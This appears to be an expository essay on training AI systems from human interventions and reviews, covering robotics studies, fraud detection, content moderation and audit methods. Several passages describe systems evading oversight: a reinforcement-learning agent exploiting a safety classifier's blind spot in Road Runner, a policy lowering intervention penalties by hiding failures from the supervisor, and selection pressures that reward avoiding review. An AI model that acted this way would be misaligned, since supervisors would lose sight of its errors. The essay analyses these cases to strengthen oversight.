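*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which robots do the work while a person supervises and takes over when necessary. The person decides when to intervene, so that the person and robot together complete their tasks reliably. Two tasks were simulated (fitting a nut over a column, and assembling a hook and hanging a wrench on it), and two used a real robot arm (inserting gears and packing coffee pods).

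Each robot started with a policy trained on 30 to 80 human demonstrations, then went through three rounds of deployment and retraining. A round ended when the amount of intervention data reached a third of the original demonstration data.

The data from these rounds are a mixture of good and bad behaviour, and Liu and colleagues used the interventions to sort them:

| Type of data | Weight in training |
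|---|---|
| Human interventions | Half of the total |
| The robot's last 15 actions before an intervention | None |
| The original demonstrations | The same as their share of the data |
| All other robot actions | The remainder |

Fifteen actions take about two seconds, which was roughly how long the operator took to react to a mistake.

The last row consists of assumed labels. Training on them was much safer than training on the insurer's automated battery claims would be, because an operator was watching the robot act and could have stopped it. Dropping the last two seconds before each intervention also removes the actions the operator was probably about to object to.

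After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues report an advantage over the best existing methods of 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. The closest competitor also gave interventions extra weight but treated all the other data the same. An ordinary imitation method did poorly even when trained on the data Sirius had collected, which suggests the weighting mattered as well as the data. In simulation, removing the special treatment of any one type of data made the policy worse, and so did raising or lowering the interventions' share from one half.

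Interventions were also the data most worth storing. When the researchers limited the memory to 500 runs and discarded those with the fewest interventions, the policy did at least as well as one trained on everything. For the nut task, this removed about 85% of the data. Discarding the runs with the most interventions did not work as well, although those runs contained the most robot mistakes.

The share of time under human control fell from round to round. That alone could mean that the robot had improved or that the operator had become more relaxed about its mistakes. But Liu and colleagues also tested each policy without human help, and the success rate rose from one policy to the next, so a more relaxed operator cannot be the whole explanation.

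These results come from a small experiment. A single operator supervised each task, so the data reflect one person's skill and tolerance for risk. On the real robot, the researchers trained each method once, picked the most promising of five saved versions after a few trials each, and then ran 32 trials with it. In so few trials, a gap of a few percentage points could easily be chance, but chance would be a less likely explanation for a gap of 27 points.

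*ARMADA* (2025) reports that human help fell faster with a system that detects failures automatically. After two rounds of retraining, the system's intervention rate had dropped by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But it needed more interventions than Sirius in the first round, because it rewinds the robot after a failure, and this higher starting rate left more room for a reduction.

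### Separating corrections from trial and error

Copying an operator's corrections can't easily make a robot faster or more skilful than the operator. *Reinforcement learning* can in principle do this, because the robot tries things out and learns from a reward, which might record whether the task succeeded. The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined the two methods in its model π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025).

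The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an operator stepping in to correct mistakes, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers then train a second model, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until success. They label an action "positive" if it improves this forecast by enough, and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections are always labeled "positive", because the researchers assume the operator knew what to do. The robot's policy trains on both kinds of action, with their labels, so that the researchers can prompt it for "positive" actions when the robot is in use.

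Adding data from the robot's own attempts improved throughput (successful completions per hour) on every task:

| Task | Attempts without human help | Attempts with corrections | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round, two rounds | None | Up by about 50% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 per round, two rounds | 360 per round | Doubled |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
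| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |

On the last two tasks, failures also fell by about half.

Only the first row separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of human corrections. The T-shirt robot received no corrections during these rounds, so its gain came from reinforcement learning, though people still judged whether its attempts succeeded. The gains were larger on tasks where operators did step in, but those tasks were also harder and left more room for improvement. Amin and colleagues did not train a version on the same attempts without the corrections, so it is unknown how much of the improvement on boxes, varied laundry or espresso came from human help.

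In another experiment, researchers trained a robot to stop folding shirts with the collar face down. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text presents this as learning without any intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes (280 and 378) for the same experiment. Unless those episodes went unused, the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

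Amin and colleagues expect corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself. Corrections are less useful for subtle matters such as speed, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts do it inconsistently. On the T-shirt task, corrections became hard to provide once the robot was nearly as fast as the people who had demonstrated the task. As a robot improves, its operator may therefore have less to teach it, even if it still makes mistakes.

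They also guarded against the feedback loop by starting each round from the original pretrained model and training it on all the data collected for the task, instead of continuing from the previous round's model. They found this helped avoid drift. Models in the hospital simulations described earlier also held up better when developers kept the old data.

### Training a replacement for the supervisor

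A robot saves little labour if an operator has to watch it all day. *UniIntervene++* therefore gives most of the operator's job to a second learning system, which decides when to intervene, what corrective action to take and when to give control back. This system learns alongside the robot's policy, and a person can still take over as a last resort.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried an early version of this idea on Atari games. A program trained by reinforcement learning normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake could injure someone. The researchers wanted a program to learn each game without ever making certain mistakes, which they called catastrophes.

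For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the program was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the program received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. The researchers set the Blocker's threshold low, so that it would block some harmless actions rather than let a catastrophe through.

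A catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the programs still learned to play well. Without oversight, a program caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker even stopped a program that the researchers had previously rewarded for moving the paddle close to the bottom.

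The Blocker failed to prevent every catastrophe in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment let the program replay part of that level, which earned it more points than going on to the harder second level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker presumably had too few examples like this, and the death rate climbed almost to that of a program with no oversight.

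Labelling errors caused part of the problem. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. A small number of labelling errors can evidently matter a great deal when another program is, in effect, searching for the cases the classifier gets wrong.

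When the researchers kept the penalty but stopped blocking, the programs still caused occasional catastrophes. In Pong, the likely reason was forgetting. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, its new data contained almost no examples of the penalty, so its avoidance sometimes weakened and it entered the zone again. A deferral system could have a similar problem if a class of cases disappears from the review queue and developers retrain only on recent labels.

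Supervision also gets more expensive as the system improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, a person had to watch for about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempt to enter the forbidden zone × 120 attempts). After the program had learned to avoid the zone, attempts were so rare that there were about 100,000 observations for each one. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they estimate at least a year of watching. They conclude that the method would not scale to more complex environments without new techniques.

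### When an intervention counts as a penalty

People can often see that a machine is doing badly without being able to do much better themselves. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake at the last second, when it should learn not to get into that position.

Their method, RLIF, therefore learns from the timing of interventions, and the corrective actions don't need to be good. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to keep interventions to a minimum. Luo and colleagues report that, across several simulated control tasks, RLIF performed two to three times better on average than the best DAgger variant, with a larger advantage when the person intervening was less skilled. They also used the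 method on a real robot with a human supervisor.

Rewarding a robot for avoiding interventions works if the supervisor is more likely to intervene when the robot acts badly. But the robot can reduce interventions either by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that the supervisor doesn't notice.

Suppose one policy fails in 5 runs out of 100 and the supervisor catches every failure, for a total penalty of 5. Another policy fails in 20 runs out of 100, but its gripper hides the damage from the camera, so the supervisor catches only a tenth of the failures, for a total penalty of 2. The reward is higher for the policy that fails four times as often, even though the supervisor intervenes only when something is wrong. A fair comparison depends on the supervisor being about equally likely to catch every kind of failure.

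RLIF's simulated supervisors made this problem unlikely. In the more realistic version, the supervisor intervened with a fixed high probability, such as 95%, whenever the robot's action was worse than the supervisor's own by more than a set margin, according to a reference estimate of each action's value. Such a supervisor misses some mistakes at random, but it doesn't consistently miss any type of mistake if the reference estimate is good.

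The Road Runner experiment shows that a learning program can find such a gap in supervision. The program was penalized for blocked actions, and it settled on a way of dying that its supervisor, at that stage a classifier, didn't block. Dying also earned it points, which gave it an added incentive. It is harder to say whether a robot would find the blind spots of an attentive person. People notice things that a small image classifier misses, but they also get bored and may not watch closely after hours with nothing to do.

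Whether a system exploits this kind of opportunity can depend on details of its training that seem unrelated. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its readers better or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Developers usually want only the first. An incentive for the second is *hidden* if the algorithm does not act on it, which can happen simply because the training method never connects an action with its later effects.

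In one very simple test, an algorithm repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Predicting zero for both would minimize its error if its predictions didn't affect the numbers. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next turn and becomes perfectly predictable. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the first number and removes all of the error on the second, so this strategy reduces total error whenever the second number's normal variance is above about 0.25.

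An ordinary learning algorithm passed the test, because it corrected each prediction using only that turn's error. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs several copies of the algorithm and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this loop, the algorithm could fail at high rates, even though the measure of accuracy had not changed. The loop compared results after many turns, so it favoured copies that had made their later predictions easier. In a simulated news recommender, adding the same loop led to earlier and larger changes in users' interests.

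None of these tests involved interventions, but the same mechanism could operate when a company chooses between versions of a model. Suppose an insurer trains every version purely to match correct labels, then tries each one for a month and keeps whichever had the fewest decisions overturned. The insurer's selection acts as the outer loop. It rewards avoiding scrutiny even though the training does not, because a version that is wrong with high confidence sends fewer of its mistakes to reviewers.

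Krueger and colleagues also tested a defence: rotating the algorithms between separate copies of the environment so that none of them benefited from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated recommender. For robots, a more direct defence is to measure success separately from interventions. Amin and colleagues' method bases its reward on whether the task succeeded, so a badly folded shirt counts as a failure even if the operator never intervened. RLIF doesn't need such a reward, which makes it easier to use but removes this protection.

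### Why the success may not carry over

Anyone can look at a shirt and see whether the robot folded it properly, even without knowing that an operator intervened. If an operator's corrections were bad, a robot trained on them would fold fewer shirts, and the developers would find out within days. They can also put the shirt back on the table and test another policy from the same starting point.

An insurance reviewer's decision has no independent check, so a model that copies the reviewer's mistakes will look more accurate. We therefore can't learn much from the robotics experiments about what happens when the people who correct a system are also the only ones who judge whether it was right. Even in physical tasks, some failures appear only later, such as when a box that looked well assembled falls apart in the van.

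The operators in Sirius also saw both the robot's confident actions and its hesitant ones, while reviewers in a deferral system don't see the cases the system is confident about. The finding that uninterrupted robot actions make good training data therefore doesn't support training on unreviewed claims.

Much of DAgger's benefit comes from stopping one mistake from leading to the next. Ross and colleagues also tried it on handwriting recognition, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess to help with the next one. A wrong guess does some harm, but the program still sees a fresh image for every letter. Training with the previous letter always correct gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. A wrong decision on one insurance claim rarely changes what is in the next, so retraining has even less of this kind of error to remove.

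## What is known from deployed systems

Card fraud detection, like the robotics tasks, has an independent check on people's decisions, because many cardholders eventually notice charges they didn't make. It is also one of the few deployed settings with detailed published measurements.

### Card fraud

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) describe a system based on the one their industrial partner used. Fixed rules block payments that are clearly fraudulent, and the system authorises the rest. A classifier then scores the authorised payments, and investigators phone cardholders about the most suspicious ones. In the main experiments, investigators could check 100 cards a day.

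The investigators' findings become training data almost immediately. The other payments get their labels later. Cardholders dispute some of them, and after a set period (a week in the main experiments) the system assumes the rest are genuine. Some of these assumed labels are wrong, because a cardholder who never reads the statement won't report a fraud.

The investigators' labels are recent, while labels that arrive later may be out of date because fraudsters keep changing their methods. Fraud is also much more common among the investigators' labels. Only about 0.2% of all payments in the data were fraudulent, but most of a precise classifier's alerts can be fraud. Because the classifier chose which cards the investigators checked, their labels include few ordinary purchases.

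One of the datasets had about 180,000 payments a day, so the investigators' answers would have had little influence on a classifier trained on all the labels together. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the later ones, and averaged their fraud probabilities. They tested this by replaying more than 75 million past payments day by day. Each day's classifier determined which cards to check, and therefore which labels the next one learned from. Unlike most of the experiments in earlier sections, this test ran the whole loop many times on real cases, although the investigators' answers came from historical records.

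The results for 2014–15 were:

| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards found per 100 checked | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' and later labels, learned separately | 37 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Correct labels for every payment in the past week | 30 | 0.96 |
| Investigators' and later labels, pooled | 25 | 0.91 |
| Later labels only | 25 | 0.94 |

Learning separately found about half as many frauds again as pooling. On data from 2013, the figures were 35 and 22.

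Surprisingly, the classifier trained on correct labels for every recent payment found fewer frauds than the one trained only on cards that investigators had labelled. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that most payments are genuine, and that a classifier must give more weight to similarly risky examples to find the riskiest cards. But the classifier trained only on investigated cards was the worst of the five on AUC, which measures how well a model ranks all the payments. It had become good at judging the sort of payment it sent to investigators, but was less good at judging payments in general.

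Reweighting the investigators' labels did not fix this. With weights, the classifier found 26 fraudulent cards per 100 instead of 32, and its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.85. The likely reason is that alerts are more probable when fraud is more probable, so the weights reduce the influence of the examples that look most like fraud. The weighted version also used a different type of random forest, which may account for some of the drop. Reweighting did help when the researchers instead drew the labelled cases at random from payments above €500.

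The researchers also looked for a better way to combine the two classifiers than a simple average, but found almost no improvement. They point out that a classifier with very little weight has little influence on which cards the investigators check, so it rarely gets the labels it needs to improve and receive more weight. This resembles the lock-in described earlier.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue against asking investigators to check payments just because the labels would be informative. Each such check would leave a riskier payment unchecked, and they expect investigators to ignore these requests. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless adds active learning to the same pair of classifiers.

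The fraud system sends investigators the cases it scores as most suspicious, whereas a deferral system sends people the cases where its confidence is low. Investigators therefore see the cases most confidently flagged as fraud and can correct the false alarms. They don't see the frauds the system misses, but cardholders report some of those. An insurer that automated both payments and refusals when its system's confidence was high would hide both kinds of error from its reviewers.

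I expect deferral systems to show the same weak performance outside the reviewed cases, because it comes from having labels for only one kind of case. They may not get the gain from learning separately, because that depends on a second source of labels, which a closed deferral pipeline lacks.

### How platforms choose which posts to review

Lykouris and Weng describe the usual practice in content moderation as setting two thresholds for a post's predicted harm. The platform automatically removes posts above the upper threshold, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers.

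Accounts from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, broadly fit this description. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) announced that automated systems would remove more content of every type when a violation was extremely likely. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a new model may have low confidence, so reviewers make the final decision and the model learns from it. Meta (2024) says it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology.

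In practice, which posts go unreviewed depends largely on staffing, not just on the lower threshold. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta automatically removes unambiguous violations and ranks the other flagged posts for review. A post near the bottom of the ranking may stay up because no reviewer gets to it. The ranking favours posts likely to be severe violations and to get many views, so reviewers don't necessarily see the ones the models are least sure about.

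A small increase in workload can greatly increase the time to a decision in this queue. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to plan its reviewing. In one example, reviewers had 1,660 hours available, and a proposed reassignment raised their workload from 1,601 to 1,653 hours. The average time to a decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22. With so little slack, a platform can't defer many more posts just because a model has become less certain. Its deferral rate may depend more on how many reviewers it employs than on how good its models are.

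### Learning from moderators' decisions

Meta has separate risk models for hate speech, nudity and so on, and their scores aren't comparable, so a score of 0.8 from one model may indicate less risk than 0.5 from another. The system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe rescales each model's scores according to how severe reviewers found the posts with those scores. It updates the rescaling every five minutes, giving more weight to recent decisions.

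The system gets only selective feedback, so it uses the optimistic approach that Lykouris and Weng criticise, moving posts up the queue when reviewers have seen few posts with similar scores.

After the final of the 2021 European football championship, users posted racist comments about Black players with emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Retraining the existing models would have taken too long, so Meta wrote a rule that looked for these emojis in discussions of football. People had to notice the problem and write the rule, but the system could then learn from reviewers' decisions how much weight to give the rule, and reduce that weight once the trend had passed.

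Meta compared this system with its previous one for 12 days in August 2021. Reviewers handled about 1.2 million jobs under the old system and just under a million under the new one. The new system raised a measure called integrity value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Integrity value multiplies a post's severity by its predicted future views plus a constant. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of reviewing a year to match the result.

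Integrity value adds up only the posts that reviewers see, so it leaves out harmless posts that the system removed automatically and harmful ones that nobody reviewed. The old system was also a machine-learning model that Meta periodically retrained, so the test mostly compares two ways of using past labels. It can't show how either would have compared with a system that had never learned from reviewers.

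Makhijani and colleagues describe how Facebook checked some of its automated judgements by sending human reviewers a sample of the posts that classifiers had flagged. Facebook chose the posts by content type, number of views and whether the classifier's score was below a threshold. In their simulation, checking more posts reduced the misclassification rate. They hid the scale of their plots to protect company information, so the paper doesn't show how high that rate was.

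Facebook also had a tool, CLARA, that estimated how often reviewers made each kind of mistake. A large platform can therefore monitor label quality, even if outsiders can't see the results.

In late 2020, Facebook reported that hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of content views, and that it had found about 95% of the hate speech before users reported it. The first figure is an estimate of how much hate speech people still saw. Neither figure measures how many harmless posts the system removed.

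Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, and Meta says many of the resulting decisions weren't very useful for training. It now ranks content for review, aiming to prioritise harmful content and improve the technology faster. By late 2024, Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) described people as stepping in when the technology misses something or needs more input.

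By 2026, Meta was planning to shift more content review to AI. TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* reports that the new systems will take over repetitive reviews and some fast-changing areas such as scams, and that Meta will rely less on outside contractors. Meta says that in early tests these systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer errors. Meta reported these results itself, and they depend on who decided what counted as an error. Experts are still supposed to train and evaluate the systems, but as contractors review fewer posts, the systems will have fewer routine human decisions to learn from.

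### Customer support at Airbnb

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that learns from customer support agents while they work. It searches for relevant help documents, and a language model drafts two replies. The agent picks the better reply, says whether they would use it, and explains why. The agent also marks which documents were relevant and adds any that were missing.

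The pilot involved 40 agents and more than 5,000 cases. Updating the models had taken three months, because Airbnb had to collect labels separately from old conversations. With labels from live work, it took weeks.

Zhao and colleagues compared the original models with versions trained on the old kind of labels (offline) and on the new kind (live):

| Measure | Original | Offline labels | Live labels |
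|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap between documents cited by the model and by people | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Agents also adopted the new system's suggestions 4.5% more often than the old one's. In direct comparisons, people preferred the new system's replies 60% of the time and the original model's 33%.

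The offline column separates the benefit of live labels from the benefit of more training data of any kind. Offline labels alone achieved about 40% to 70% of the total improvement, depending on the measure.

Filtering may explain much of the rest. Before training, Airbnb used a language model to discard labels that looked inconsistent or unreliable, which removed 14% of the examples for document search and 35% of those for writing replies. Without the filter, training on live labels produced scores of 0.670 and 0.394 on the two search measures and 0.112 on citations, the same as training on offline labels.

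The test also favoured the live labels. Zhao and colleagues trained on the first 90% of these labels and tested on the last 10%, so the training and test labels came from the same process. The agents had seen the system's suggestions when they made the labels, which can make a model look more accurate than it is, as the experiment with crowdworkers showed. The helpfulness score came partly from a model trained on people's earlier preferences.

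Agents' labels were more consistent with their replies when the agents did the labeling during live work. Agreement on which documents were relevant rose from 44% to 92%. But this doesn't show that the labels were correct. An agent who misunderstood the refund policy could mark the wrong document as relevant and give the customer the wrong answer, and the label would still be consistent with the reply.

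Agents' stated preferences also differed from what they were willing to send. Training on their stronger preferences raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the researchers kept only the preferred replies that agents had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. A decision that settles a real case may therefore be a better label than an opinion about it, at least for some purposes.

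Each of the four labelling steps took agents a median of one to two minutes, and they labelled about 11 cases a day. Zhao and colleagues report that these agents stayed about as productive as the others, but warn that they might tire of labelling over a longer period. In a separate test with about 2,000 cases, agents could delay most of the labelling until after the conversation without losing consistency, except for missing documents, where agreement was 76.5% for immediate labels and 63.9% for delayed ones.

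Airbnb's system doesn't defer cases, because an agent handles every conversation. It can influence the agents, but they still see its confident errors. The researchers suggest that a larger version could make labelling optional and collect labels mainly when the system is uncertain, then weight them to correct for the selection. That would make it more like a deferral system, and the weights would work only if confident cases still had some chance of being labelled.

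### How quickly to learn from a correction

Retraining more often isn't always better. *Learning from Accountants* (2026) discusses this problem in invoice coding, which means recording the vendor, property and account for each bill. It is a post on a Northeastern University site by someone who works with the invoicing company PredictAP. PredictAP's system sends an invoice to an accountant when it has low confidence in any of those three fields, and retrains daily on the corrections.

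A system that learns too quickly may copy an accountant's one-off mistake. If it learns too slowly, accountants have to keep correcting the same error, which is frustrating.

Suppose accountants wrongly change the account on 5% of a vendor's invoices, and the system adopts a new account after a single correction. One mistake can then send the vendor's later bills to the wrong account, and if the system assigns the new account high confidence, nobody will check them. If the system instead waits for three matching corrections in a row, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the next three are all wrong is only 1 in 8,000. But if the vendor sends one bill a month, the system takes three months to learn a genuine change, no matter how often it retrains. Waiting also doesn't help much if the accountants all misunderstand the same rule, because their mistakes will match.

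The post also suggests using weaker signals, such as how long an accountant spends on a field, which could indicate that the case is difficult. It points out a problem with confidence scores, too. A score of 90% should mean that the system gets nine out of ten comparable invoices right, but invoices differ in so many ways that it is unclear which are comparable.

The author expects the share of invoices that need significant human work to shrink as the system learns. That is plausible, but the post gives no measurements.

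### Assistants, shops, robots and cars

For some better-known products, the evidence comes mostly from news reports and company statements. These show how much a system depended on people at one moment, but they rarely show whether training on those people's decisions reduced the dependence.

Facebook launched M, an assistant inside its Messenger app, in 2015. Users could ask for almost anything, and human staff completed the requests that the software couldn't handle. Facebook called these workers trainers and intended the software to learn from what they did. It closed M in January 2018. Wired reported that month, citing one person familiar with the project, that M had never automated more than 30% of requests. Facebook said it would use what it had learned from the project elsewhere.

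Google's Duplex phones restaurants to book tables. In 2019, Google told the New York Times that people made about 25% of the calls from the start and stepped in during about 15% of the calls that began automatically, so people were involved in about 36% of calls. Google had said in 2018 that operators supervised calls in real time to train the system for new tasks. The 2019 figures cover only one point in time, so they don't show whether this training reduced the need for people.

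Reported rates of human review depend on what counts as a review, as the dispute over Amazon's Just Walk Out shows. The system uses cameras and sensors to charge shoppers without a checkout. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, when Amazon's target was 50. Amazon said this misrepresented the reviewers' role. It said they mainly labelled data to improve the system, and checked only the small minority of shopping visits where the technology couldn't confidently determine the purchases.

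Both sides agree that people's work was used in training, but they disagree about how many purchases needed a person to settle the bill. A single count of "reviews" could include both fallback decisions, where a person decides what to charge, and training data, where a person labels a video after the customer has been charged.

1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025. When a Wall Street Journal columnist tried the robot that month, a remote operator controlled it for every task she saw. 1X plans to have operators take over chores that the robot can't do yet, with the owner's permission, and to have the robot learn from the data. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, expected NEO to do most household tasks by itself when customers received it in 2026. The columnist's visit was too early to test that forecast.

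Driverless cars also fall back on human help. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that staff at Cruise, then owned mainly by General Motors, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time, and that many cars resolved the problem before anyone looked, because they sent requests early. Both figures could be accurate, since the first is a rate per distance and the second is a share of time.

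Vogt added that the rate was already so low that reducing it further wouldn't save much money. A company may therefore let its deferral rate level off even if the system could still improve. Neither figure shows whether Cruise used the operators' answers for training.

### Why a falling deferral rate can mislead

The *deferral rate* is the share of cases that a system passes to people. It is easy to measure and closely related to cost, so companies often present a decline as progress. The rate can also fall because the operator lowered the threshold, the cases became easier, reviewers were short of time, or the model became overconfident.

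Suppose the insurer from the earlier example retrains its model and then defers 1,000 of its 10,000 daily claims instead of 2,000. Assume the system still makes 240 errors a day and reviewers still get 8% of their claims wrong.

| | Deferral rate | Errors on the 1,000 newly automated claims | Total errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20% | – | 400 |
| After retraining, if the model learned well | 10% | 10 | 330 |
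| After retraining, if it became overconfident | 10% | 300 | 620 |

Reviewing costs fall by half in both cases. The insurer could tell them apart only by checking some of the newly automated claims.

None of the accounts of M, Duplex, Just Walk Out, NEO or Cruise gives an error rate for the cases the system handled alone. Airbnb measured whether its labels were consistent, but not how often they were wrong. Only the fraud and customer support studies compare a system that learned from people's live decisions with one that didn't, and the fraud study did so by replaying old payments.

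The deferral rate can also rise when a system is improving. If a driverless car company expands from quiet suburbs to a busy city centre, its cars may defer to humans more often even though their driving has improved. M had the same difficulty from the start, because users could ask it for anything. Facebook could have automated a much larger share of requests without improving the software, by limiting M to restaurant bookings.

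## How to measure the errors that reviewers never see

Reviewers' decisions are a poor test of whether retraining has improved the model, because training on those decisions tends to make the model agree with reviewers more often, whether or not they were right. Suppose reviewers get 8% of deferred claims wrong. A model that was always right would agree with them on 92% of those claims, while a model that copied them perfectly, mistakes included, would agree on all of them. An insurer that chose the model with the higher agreement would get the one that is wrong on 8% of deferred claims.

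Reviewers also see only the deferred claims. An independent check therefore needs a random audit, so that the confidence score doesn't select the claims, and blind review, which helps keep the system from influencing the labels.

### Random audits

The insurer in the running example automates 8,000 claims a day and gets 240 of them wrong. Auditing a random 1% of the automated claims adds 80 reviews a day to the existing 2,000, or 4% more work. In a week, auditors would check 560 claims and should find about 17 errors. From this they would estimate an error rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 5%.

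About 35 of those claims would be for home batteries, the new type, and about 14 of the 35 would be wrong. That sample is too small to estimate the error rate precisely (the interval runs from about 26% to 56%), but the other 525 claims would contain only about three errors, so the problem would be hard to miss. Nobody has to suspect battery claims in advance, but someone has to sort the errors by claim type.

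Auditors make mistakes too, and these matter more when the system is usually right. If auditors caught every real error but also wrongly overturned 2% of the correct decisions, they would report about 11 false errors a week on top of the 17 real ones. A second person could easily recheck those 28 claims. But any errors the auditors missed would stay hidden, because nobody would look at those claims again.

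By the *rule of three*, if an audit of *n* claims finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If an audit of 560 claims finds no errors, the limit is about 0.54%, or about 43 errors a day among 8,000 claims.

An audit can miss a rare type of claim for weeks. Suppose eight claims a day are of a rare type that the system always gets wrong. A week's audit has a 57% chance of including none of them. The insurer would need to audit about 3,000 claims, which would take more than five weeks, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

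### Weighting by the chance of review

Once the insurer knows about the battery claims, it may want to audit more of them. If it audits 20% of battery claims and 1% of the rest, auditors will check about 175 claims a day and find about 40 errors. The raw error rate will be 23%, far above the true 3%, because battery claims are overrepresented in the sample.

The weights used earlier for storm claims correct this. A reviewed battery claim counts as 5 because it had a one in five chance of review, and any other reviewed automated claim counts as 100. The 40 battery errors represent 200, and the other errors, about two every five days, represent an average of 40 a day, which gives the correct total of 240.

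The estimate leaves out claims that have no chance of review. Suppose the insurer saves money by exempting claims with confidence scores above 0.99 from review, and all the battery claims score above that. The estimate would then be at most 40 errors a day. The confidence interval would not account for errors in the exempt claims, because it covers only claims that could have entered the sample.

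Very small chances of review also cause problems. An error found among claims with a 0.1% chance of review counts as 1,000 errors, so the estimate jumps whenever auditors find one. The theorem on random deferral showed that no rule eliminates this problem entirely.

Medicine has a similar problem, called *verification bias*. Patients with a positive test are more likely to get the biopsy that settles whether they have the disease, so a study of biopsied patients misses many of the cases that the test failed to detect. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a way to correct for this in 1983. The invented figures below show how it works.

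| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 100 | 90 |
| Disease found by biopsy | 80 | 9 |
| Estimated disease among all patients | 80 | 90 |

Among the biopsied patients, the test caught 80 of 89 cases, or 90%. But only 90 of the 900 patients with negative tests had a biopsy, and 9 of those 90 had the disease. If the same share of all 900 had the disease, the test caught 80 of 170 cases, or 47%.

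This correction assumes that biopsied patients are like other patients with the same test result and recorded characteristics. If doctors chose to biopsy the patients who looked ill, the estimate of 90 is too high. A random audit avoids this problem because it selects cases by chance.

### Searching for confident errors

Random audits are a slow way to find rare errors. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) discusses a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the firm's classifier catches 95% of hateful pages, someone would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed.

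As an alternative, researchers paid people to find the classifier's mistakes. Workers on a crowdsourcing site received one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong, with the largest bonuses for its most confident errors. Trusted judges decided what each page really contained.

The incentives took several attempts to get right. At first, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Others submitted random pages and claimed the classifier was wrong about all of them. The researchers then made the search for missed pages a separate task, so the system could immediately reject pages the classifier had clearly flagged.

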